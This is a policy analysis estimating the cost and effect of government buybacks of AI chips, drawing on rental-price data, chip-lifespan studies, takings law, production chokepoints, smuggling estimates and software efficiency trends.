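At late-2026 rental prices, a government would need about $8 billion to buy 1% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and between $75 billion and $95 billion to buy 10%. At October 2025 rental prices, these figures would be about 40% lower.

An owner who surrenders a chip gives up either its second-hand value or the income from keeping it, whichever is higher. The owner may also have contracts, a loan and a building that depend on the chip. The reservation price, P, is therefore

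P = max(S, I) + L

- S is what the chip would fetch second-hand.
- I is the rent it would earn over the rest of its life, minus running costs, in today's money.
- L is what the owner loses besides the chip, such as penalties for breaking a contract.

Rent is a reasonable measure of what chips are worth even to companies that run their own products on them, because those companies could rent the chips out and would have to rent others if they gave them up.

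### New and second-hand prices

Nvidia does not publish prices for its data-centre chips, so analysts estimate them from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These figures fit a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of that generation, or $25,000 each. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. These prices exclude the rest of the server, and a complete H100 server costs roughly $35,000 per chip.

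Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, costs about $7.8 million, against $3.99 million for a Blackwell GB300 rack, according to Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for cloud computing. An owner who expects to pay that much for a replacement has more reason to keep old chips.

There is little evidence on second-hand prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud company's blog post, found dealers asking $25,000 to $35,000 for H100 cards in July, about the price of a new one in 2023. The same month, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. The company told SiliconANGLE that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, but it gave no prices (*Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

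*AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that the second-hand market probably could not absorb large numbers of chips at good prices. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceed $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips is far smaller. The 2026 shortage has weakened that argument for small lots, but a hyperscaler selling half a million H100s at once would still push the price down. Rental income therefore matters more than resale value for the largest owners.

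### What chips earn in rent

H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most people in the industry had until then expected them to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

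Later figures come from sources that measure different things. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives prices from the trading platform Ornn, where H100 rents had risen 22% in a month. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the new prices of Nebius, which rents out AI chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares rates in actual deals with advertised rates, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers Blackwell chips. The table shows rents in dollars per chip per hour.

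| Measure, 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, March | 2.35 | – | – | – |
| Ornn, 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | – |
| Nebius list price, from 1 October | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Actual deals, mid-October | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| Advertised rates, mid-October | 3.53 | – | – | – |
| Implied price, 28 November | – | – | 9.52 | 10.85 |

List rental prices are for customers who want a few chips at short notice, and large customers negotiate lower rates. In mid-October, advertised H100 rates were almost 30% above those in actual deals. If a government tied its payments to rents, it would have to name one index in the law, or owners would argue for the highest.

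The shortage has not raised rental prices for every old chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the advertised prices of 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly rate rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. The set of listings changes from month to month, so these trends are approximate.

### How long a chip lasts

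The price of buying out a chip depends as much on its remaining life as on its rent. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that chips running at 60% to 70% of capacity last one or two years, and three at most, because heat and electrical stress wear them out.

Chips fail often in large clusters. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, and traced more than half of them to the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have been losing chips at a rate of about 10% a year. The real rate was probably much lower, since engineers can clear many faults with a restart or a repair. This rate is evidence against a maximum life of three years, as is the fact that customers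 are still renting H100s from 2023.

Chips can also become outdated while they still work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For all notable models, the median was closer to two years. After that, owners can still use the chip to run finished models, which accounts for much of the recent demand for H100s.

### The argument over write-offs

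When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A longer assumed life means a smaller cost each year and higher reported profits. The Economist, quoted in The Chip Letter, notes that hyperscalers typically assume a life of four to six years, while others think two or three years is more realistic.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the companies of stretching their depreciation schedules. According to Fortune (2025), he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated, partly because software written for new chips can also improve old ones. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development,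 while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

The dispute affects what owners say their chips are worth. Suppose a company bought an H100 for $28,000 in January 2024. After three years, it would value the chip in its accounts at $14,000 on a six-year schedule and at nothing on a three-year one. Rents suggest that the chip is now worth more than either figure. Burry's warning therefore looks wrong so far for H100s, although it could still prove right if the shortage ends. In any case, a government should not use the owner's accounts to set a price. Most of RWE's coal units were due to be fully written off before they closed, and Germany still agreed to pay €2.6 billion for them.

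### One H100, worked through

An H100 that its owner bought at the start of 2024 and rents to customers has three years left at the top of Epoch AI's range of lifespans.

1. **Rent.** At $2.74 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, the chip earns about $24,000. The owner gets paid for every hour because most customers rent on long contracts.
2. **Running costs.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, which makes 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and similar overheads add 14% to the power the computing equipment uses. The chip's share of that equipment is therefore about 1,230 watts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives yearly running costs of $0.9 billion per gigawatt, or about $1,100 for this chip.
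3. **Falling rent.** Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If rents follow, the H100's rent falls by a third a year, to $16,100 in the second year and $10,800 in the third.
4. **Discounting.** Money that arrives later is worth less today. SemiAnalysis says that long contracts usually earn cloud companies a yearly return in the teens, so 15% is a fair rate.

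After running costs, the owner earns $22,900, $15,000 and $9,700 in the three years. Discounted at 15%, these earnings are worth about $38,000, more than a new H100 cost in 2025. The rent is high partly because it also pays for the server and the building, and partly because customers cannot get enough newer chips.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Value of the chip |
|---|---|
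| None | $38,000 |
| Rent stays at $2.74 for all three years | $52,000 |
| Two years of life left | $31,000 |
| One year of life left | $20,000 |
| Rent starts at $1.70, as in October 2025 | $22,000 |

A different assumption about either the starting rent or the remaining life changes the estimated cost by tens of thousands of dollars, and the owner knows more than the government about the remaining life.

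### Contracts, loans and the building

Customers have already booked much of this hardware. SemiAnalysis describes AI laboratories signing four- and five-year deals for whole clusters of 50 megawatts or more, at roughly 480 GB300 chips per megawatt. The cloud company then borrows against the contract for about as long. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the computing on to the laboratory, because lenders trust the hyperscaler more. Buying such a cluster could therefore mean compensating the hyperscaler as well as the owner, the lender and the laboratory.

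A cheap old contract does not make the chip cheaper to buy. If a laboratory pays $1.70 an hour for an H100 that would now rent for $2.74, the owner loses only $1.70 an hour by giving it up, but the laboratory loses a discount worth about $9,100 a year. Unless someone compensates both, at least one of them will be worse off. Some owners have also received more than 20% of the contract price in advance, which they might have to refund.

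Compensating owners for their buildings costs most when they can't refill them with new chips. Epoch AI estimates that everything other than computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $17,000 per H100. A price that includes three years of lost rent already covers the building's use for those years, so adding the whole $17,000 would pay for them twice. But buildings last much longer than chips. An owner who may buy new chips loses a few months' use of the building. If the law also limits new purchases, the owner loses the building's later years too, unless someone else wants the site and its power connection. A buyback with a cap on purchases would therefore remove more computing but cost more per chip.

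### From 1% to 10% of the installed base

Buying one per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 200,000, would cost $7.6 billion at $38,000 each. That price comes from one kind of chip, and newer chips would have more years of rental income left.

Pricing the chips at what owners originally paid gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $355 billion spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, or some $18,000 per H100-equivalent. One per cent of the total is about $3.6 billion. The total excludes servers, and it counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at what the two companies paid their manufacturers. Few owners would accept their original price while rents are this high.

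| | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents bought | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Cost at what owners paid | $3.6 billion | $36 billion |
| Cost at rental value | $7.6 billion | $76 billion |

If the stock has grown to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's growth forecast implies, the rental-value figures rise to between $15 billion and $23 billion for 1% of the stock and between $150 billion and $230 billion for 10%. All of these figures are prices for chips surrendered, and the price per chip would be higher if measured by the net reduction in the stock.

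Google alone expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note from an investment manager. At that rate, the 1% programme would cost about as much as Google spends in two weeks, and the 10% programme about as much as it spends in four and a half months. But both programmes are very large by the standards of public buybacks. Germany promised coal owners about €5.1 billion in total, less than the 1% programme would cost.

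### Why the average price misleads

Each chip the government removes makes the others scarcer, so their rental prices rise and their owners ask more for them. Multiplying $38,000 by the number of chips leaves out this increase.

How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in use for each 1% rise in price. Nobody has a good estimate of it for AI computing. SemiAnalysis calls demand relatively inelastic for now, because many customers get back several times what they spend on AI tools. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

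If the elasticity is e and the government removes a fraction f of all chips, rents rise by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1/e). The following figures assume that e is 0.5, that no extra chips arrive, and that a chip's value rises in proportion to its rent. They start from the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

| Share removed | Cost at $38,000 each | Rise in rents | Cost at the final price |
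|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7.6 billion | 2% | $7.8 billion |
| 10% | $76 billion | 23% | $94 billion |
| 30% | $228 billion | 104% | $465 billion |
| 50% | $380 billion | 300% | $1.5 trillion |

In the last column, every seller receives the final price, because owners who expect the price to rise will wait for it. If demand were twice as responsive to price, removing half of the chips would cost about $760 billion. A small buyback can therefore be done at close to today's price, while a large one could cost several times that price per chip.

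New chips would keep the price down because customers could buy them instead of bidding for old ones, but the new chips would also replace much of what the government had removed.

### When the law requires payment

In a voluntary buyback, the buyer has to offer each owner a price they will accept, but in a compulsory one, the government has to pay only what the courts require, which may be less.

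In the United States, just compensation normally means the market value of the property and does not usually cover other losses to the owner's business. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel mill's whole output, and the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company with a contract to buy some of that steel. Laboratories that rent computing from cloud companies could also go uncompensated, although one that leases particular machines might have a stronger claim. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat the government took during World War II, the Court held that the owner could not claim the part of the market price that came from the government's own demand. Chip owners would therefore have trouble charging for scarcity that the buyback itself had created. At July's asking prices of $25,000 to $35,000, two million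 H100s would cost $50 billion to $70 billion.

Whether the government must pay depends on how it writes the law. In 2018 the ATF, the federal firearms agency, decided that an existing ban on machine guns covered bump stocks, which are attachments that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Owners had until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. Several sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the cases, reasoning that the government was protecting the public from dangerous goods and was not taking property for public use. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) an appeals court upheld the dismissals for a narrower reason, that the owners' rights had always been subject to the machine gun ban and to the agency's power to interpret it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns, which undercut the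 appeals court's reasoning.

Maryland banned bump stocks and similar devices in 2018. A federal appeals court upheld the ban without compensation in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) because the state had not required owners to hand over their devices to anyone. The raisin farmer in *Horne* won his takings case because the government did require him to hand over part of his crop. A law that ordered companies to deliver their chips to the government would resemble *Horne*, while one that banned using the chips and left owners to scrap them would more closely resemble Maryland's. The Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. Chip owners would answer that they bought lawful equipment at great expense, when no ban limited their rights. Courts weigh such expectations, so the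 outcome is uncertain.

A ban without payment would be cheaper, but it would give owners a reason to sell their chips abroad. That may be a better argument for paying them than the constitutional one.

German courts make a similar distinction. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, months after it had extended their operating lives. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. It still required compensation for electricity that the companies could no longer produce under their 2002 allowances, and for investments they made during the few months when the law allowed the plants to run longer. In 2020 the court found Parliament's first compensation law inadequate. Under a 2021 settlement, Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion, RWE €880 million,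 and EnBW and E.ON much smaller sums, and Vattenfall dropped an international arbitration claim against Germany.

The court tied compensation to promises in law, so a government that gives data-centre owners guarantees now could owe them more later. The case also took ten years, long enough for an H100 to become worthless. But American law lets the government take property first and argue about the price afterwards, so a long dispute need not delay removal.

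### Who might pay, and what they would get

Taxpayers would get a lower risk from advanced AI, if that risk exists and the programme reduces it, but the money would go mainly to some of the richest companies in the world. Five hyperscalers own 71% of capacity, so if they sold in proportion to their share they would receive about $54 billion of a $76 billion programme. They would also welcome the cash. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that by the third quarter their capital spending would exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Voters who worry about AI might reasonably object to financing the companies building it.

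If the owners who keep their chips funded the buyback, they would get higher rents in return, as the boat owners who stayed in the Pacific fishery got a larger share of the catch. In the example above, removing 10% of chips raises the value of the other 18 million by about $160 billion, well over the $94 billion that the sellers receive. In principle, the remaining owners could pay for the whole programme and still profit, if they rent their chips out and nobody can bring in new ones. But companies that agreed among themselves to shut down capacity and raise prices would break competition law in most countries, so a government would have to authorise the arrangement.

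Several states could share the cost, so that each would be paying to reduce the others' hardware as well as its own. This addresses the objection that a country running a buyback alone weakens itself. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent. In 1999 its fund, financed by industrialised countries, agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

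Dividing the bill for chips would be harder. If each state paid its own owners according to the capacity on its territory, the United States would pay about $55 billion of the $76 billion and China about $8 billion. Countries with few chips would share any benefit without paying for it. Asking them to contribute might raise little, as Ecuador found when it asked other countries to pay it to leave its oil in the ground. The United States and China would also disagree about how to divide the cuts. An equal percentage cut would preserve the American lead that China wants to close, while a cut to equal totals would fall almost entirely on American companies.

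## Would new or smuggled chips replace the ones surrendered?

At the growth rate of late 2026, sales of new chips would make up for a buyback of 20% of the world's AI chips in under three months, so a buyback without a limit on new chips can only delay growth. Smugglers move far fewer chips than factories make, but smuggling would matter more if governments limited production. Better software would also let the remaining chips do more work each year.

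### How many months a removal buys

Suppose the installed base, S, doubles every T months, so after t months it is S × 2^(t/T). A government then removes a share f, which leaves S × (1 − f). If the smaller stock also doubles every T months, it returns to its old size when

(1 − f) × 2^(t/T) = 1

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the delay:

t = T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

If the stock doubles every nine months (T = 9), removing 20% of it sets growth back by 9 × log₂(1.25), or about 2.9 months. Removing 50% sets growth back by nine months, because the remaining half has to double once.

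The formula treats sales of new chips as proportional to the stock, so halving the stock also halves sales. This overstates how long the buyback's effect lasts, because chip factories already sell nearly all they can make and would not cut production because a government had destroyed old chips. If sales continue as before, owners add S × (2^(t/T) − 1) in t months, and they replace the removed amount, f × S, after T × log₂(1 + f) months.

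| Share removed | Delay in months, T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 12 | T = 9, sales unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 23.3 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 8.3 |

The last column matters most for very large buybacks. Even if governments collected 90% of the world's chips, factories could replace them in about eight months, as long as they still found buyers.

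Buying back 10% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would therefore gain five or six weeks, at a cost of $76 billion to $94 billion on the estimates above. To gain six months, a government would have to remove 37% of the stock according to the formula, or 59% if sales did not fall.

Most of this recovery would come from purchases that would have happened anyway. Replacement caused by the scheme itself, r, could be high for one company or country, but worldwide it would be close to zero until manufacturers built more factories, because each extra order would take chips from another customer.

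### Seven months or nine?

Epoch AI reports that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It also reports, in work by Juniewicz and You, that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI got the seven-month figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. That trend includes the surge of 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales outweigh all earlier ones. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later.

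Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and that owners installed 2.7 times as much new capacity as in 2024. A stock that tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents must have gained about 13 million during the year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, owners will add about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, doubling roughly every eight and a half to nine months. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports annual growth of 2.6-fold, which fits this pattern.

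Nine months is therefore the better figure for a buyback that would start in 2027 or later. It is also more favourable to buybacks, since a seven-month doubling time would shorten every delay by more than a fifth. Growth could speed up again. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, so the recent slowdown may be a pause between generations.

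### What a limit on new chips would change

The next table shows how a stock of 100 changes under three rules for new chips, with and without an initial 20% buyback. The assumptions are that sales grew 2.5-fold a year beforehand, that every chip lasts exactly four years, and that the buyback removes the same share of chips of every age.

| Rule for new chips | Start | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
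|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,560 | 3,910 |
| No limit, with buyback | 80 | 231 | 608 | 1,550 | 3,910 |
| Sales frozen at the latest yearly level | 100 | 158 | 209 | 246 | 246 |
| Sales frozen, with buyback | 80 | 138 | 192 | 234 | 246 |
| No new chips | 100 | 96 | 86 | 62 | 0 |
| No new chips, with buyback | 80 | 77 | 69 | 49 | 0 |

Without a limit on new sales, the buyback leaves the stock less than 3% smaller after two years than it would otherwise be. Freezing annual sales at their latest level slows growth a great deal, but the stock still grows about 2.5-fold because far more chips are sold each year than wear out. To hold the stock at 100, governments would have to cut sales to 25 a year, about 40% of the latest level.

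If nobody sells new chips, the stock shrinks without any payment to owners, but slowly at first. About three fifths of the chips are less than a year old when sales stop, so only 4% wear out in the first year and 14% in the first two. A buyback is most useful in those years because it makes the stock a fifth smaller immediately. The stock then stays a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be until the last chips wear out.

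Real chips would not all fail at exactly four years old. Owners also retire many working chips because better ones become available, and they would not have that reason if nobody made better ones. The stock would probably shrink more slowly than the table shows, so the effect of a buyback would last longer.

A halt in sales would save the government the cost of buying chips but would cost the industry more. Nvidia would lose most of its data-centre revenue, and customers would go without the chips that would otherwise have been made. Governments would also face demands for compensation from manufacturers, who have borrowed and invested to build more capacity.

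### Where governments could limit production

AI chips pass through a few companies on the way to a data centre. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book warning about superintelligence, describes the main ones in its notes on a draft treaty:

- Nvidia designs most AI chips.
- TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run.
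- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on those processors.
- Two or three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of all AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. TSMC makes chips for all three, so a limit at its factories would cover them all.

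The notes propose that inspectors monitor memory production, processor manufacturing, packaging, testing and server assembly. At least with today's designs, inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so phone and car makers would lose little.

A limit on production would need to measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but their combined capacity doubled because the newer chips were faster. Counting only chips would have missed about a third of that increase.

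The companies are in a few countries, so only a few governments would have to agree to a production limit, but each would give up a great deal. Taiwan would have to restrain its most important company, and the Netherlands and South Korea would lose exports. The United States has the most legal leverage, since its export rules already cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But those rules control who may buy chips. Limiting how many are made, including for American buyers, would probably need a new law.

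China would also have to agree. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei supplied about 5% of the computing capacity that the five largest designers sold in the first quarter of 2024, though the Huawei figures are rough. If every other company stopped and Huawei kept that output, it would add about three points a year to the stock of 100 in the table above. That would be too little to quickly replace the chips surrendered in a 20% buyback, but Huawei would have a strong reason to expand because it would be the only large seller left.

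The treaty notes are stricter about factory equipment than about chips because chips last a few years, while the equipment can make them for many. A country could also join the treaty, build up an industry and then leave. Members would freely sell chips to one another under monitoring, while countries outside would get none, which gives them a reason to join. The notes also discuss banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved infeasible. That would reduce the risk of diversion, but the world would lose the ordinary uses of those chips.

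Scher and colleagues considered a harsher option, in which governments decommission both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries time to respond. If the chips were still in place, it could resume AI development almost at once. The delay is the best argument for combining a buyback with a production limit, since neither measure alone would create it. But Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under monitoring, because they want people to keep using existing AI models and think that inspections backed by enforcement would be enough.

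### Chips that leave the country, and computing that moves abroad

An owner who expects a buyback can sell chips to a foreign buyer before it opens, as some Chinese miners did with their machines after the 2021 ban. In a voluntary scheme, owners would do this whenever foreign buyers offered more than the government. In a compulsory one, they would do it to avoid a low price. Chips sold this way are not counted in G and the government pays nothing for them, but the world's stock stays the same.

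American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, where buyers pay the most. Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2026, believe that most of the restricted Nvidia chips reaching China come from re-exports from the United States, more than from any other source. If they are right, chips are already leaving the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, for China, and a low buyback price would increase that flow.

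Companies can also surrender their own chips and rent computing in another country. No equipment crosses a border, and world capacity falls by the amount the government destroys. But the companies carry on with the same work, and other customers of the foreign data centre go without or pay more. The buyback would partly achieve the aim of reducing total computing, but it would do very little to restrain the country's own AI developers. Higher rents would also draw new chips to countries without a buyback.

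Chinese developers have rented chips in foreign data centres. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that engineers from a Chinese company went to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. Such renting was generally legal until the American rule of November 2026.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, and the main smuggling estimates leave it out. Bloomberg reported that one large provider, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. If the chips Nvidia counted are the same mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the rest, they come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That figure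 covers all the chips at Megaspeed's sites, regardless of who rents them.

Foreign demand seems important to Malaysia's data-centre industry. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had stopped about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres as the industry waited for American controls. Some bankers may have been reacting to the smuggling investigation rather than to the loss of Chinese customers.

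### How many chips smugglers move

Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of how many chips would escape a restriction, because the United States has tried to stop it since 2022. Every estimate of its scale relies on partial evidence because the exports are illegal.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average, and single-card listings about 400. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that they are probably unreliable. CNAS combined them with press reports and estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that work to 2025.

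Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approached the same quantity from both ends of the trade:

1. Indictments and news reports described about 282,000 H100-equivalents that sellers had allegedly diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this for false or overstated allegations and increased it for cases that nobody had discovered, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. This gave about 530,000.
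2. Reporters' accounts of the Chinese market gave the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year. Multiplying them, and adding chips that buyers imported without a dealer, gave about 700,000.
3. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and about a third of China's. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Epoch AI's lower bound for Megaspeed is zero, because chips that Nvidia did not find at a site may not have gone to China. The assumed share of diverted chips that investigators find matters even more. A 10% share implies a true total eight times as large as an 80% share does.

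Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on detecting individual cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, adds that the servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 H100s at roughly $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, but the gap cannot be converted into a number of chips with any confidence. A server with eight H100s costs about $280,000, so the shipments must have included cheaper machines.

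Nanos and colleagues compare the chips that leave manufacturing countries with the data centres they can find outside China. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure is the data centres' total power draw, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s or, if all the chips were Blackwells, about 720,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. The estimate extends almost a year later than Epoch AI's, so the two may be closer than they seem.

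SemiAnalysis also uses public statistics to identify at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. It considers the trade suspicious because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. The same article reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but this is weaker evidence. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so legal trade through third countries also widens the gap. The category also includes ordinary servers.

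| Source | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Marketplace listings and press reports |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS figures carried forward |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged diversions and number of sellers |
| Juniewicz | April 2024 to June 2025 | $3.2 billion, Malaysia only | Mismatched customs records |
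| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Chips shipped less chips located outside China |

Individual cases show very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, together worth $13.4 million, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a single seizure worth nearly as much as those 50 shipments combined. Malaysia had introduced permits for shipping American AI chips the year before.

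For a buyback, the number of chips smuggled each year is more useful than the total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. If they took chips that would otherwise have gone to a 10% buyback, smuggling at that rate would divert about a quarter of those chips in a year. Smugglers would have a strong incentive to do this, since Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Smuggling may decline, however, since Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries.

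Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Even a few per cent of the world's chips could therefore matter, though that is small next to the growth in legal sales. One per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents. Running at peak speed in one building, they would take less than a day to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow for a training run. This is a worst case, because smuggled chips are mostly scattered in much smaller lots. The risk matters for a treaty that aims to prevent every large training run, and much less for a government that only wants to slow the growth of computing.

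### Software that needs fewer chips

Even a fixed stock of chips would become more powerful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, the stock's effective capacity doubles about every 7.6 months.

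The delay formula also applies to software. With no new chips, better software would make up for a 20% removal in about 2.4 months and a 50% removal in 7.6 months. If the stock is also growing 2.5-fold a year, effective capacity grows 7.5-fold a year and would recover from a 20% removal in only about six weeks.

These figures compare the smaller stock with what the original stock could do on the day of the buyback. With the same new software, a developer with a fifth fewer chips would still train weaker models than it could have with all of them. That difference might matter to a supporter of AI limits, especially when a few companies are competing to train the most capable models. For someone worried about AI reaching a fixed level of dangerous ability, the buyback would only delay that point.

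Running finished models is getting cheaper even faster. Roodman and Emberson of Epoch AI, whose study Stewart summarises, found that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Better hardware explains part of this, since a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Software, smaller models and lower profit margins together account for the rest, roughly a ninefold fall each year.

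The number of AI agents that can run at once can depend more on the choice of model than on the number of chips. Li estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs much less computing power per agent. Users who lost half their chips could therefore run as many agents as before by switching some to a model that needs less computing power, if they accepted weaker results.

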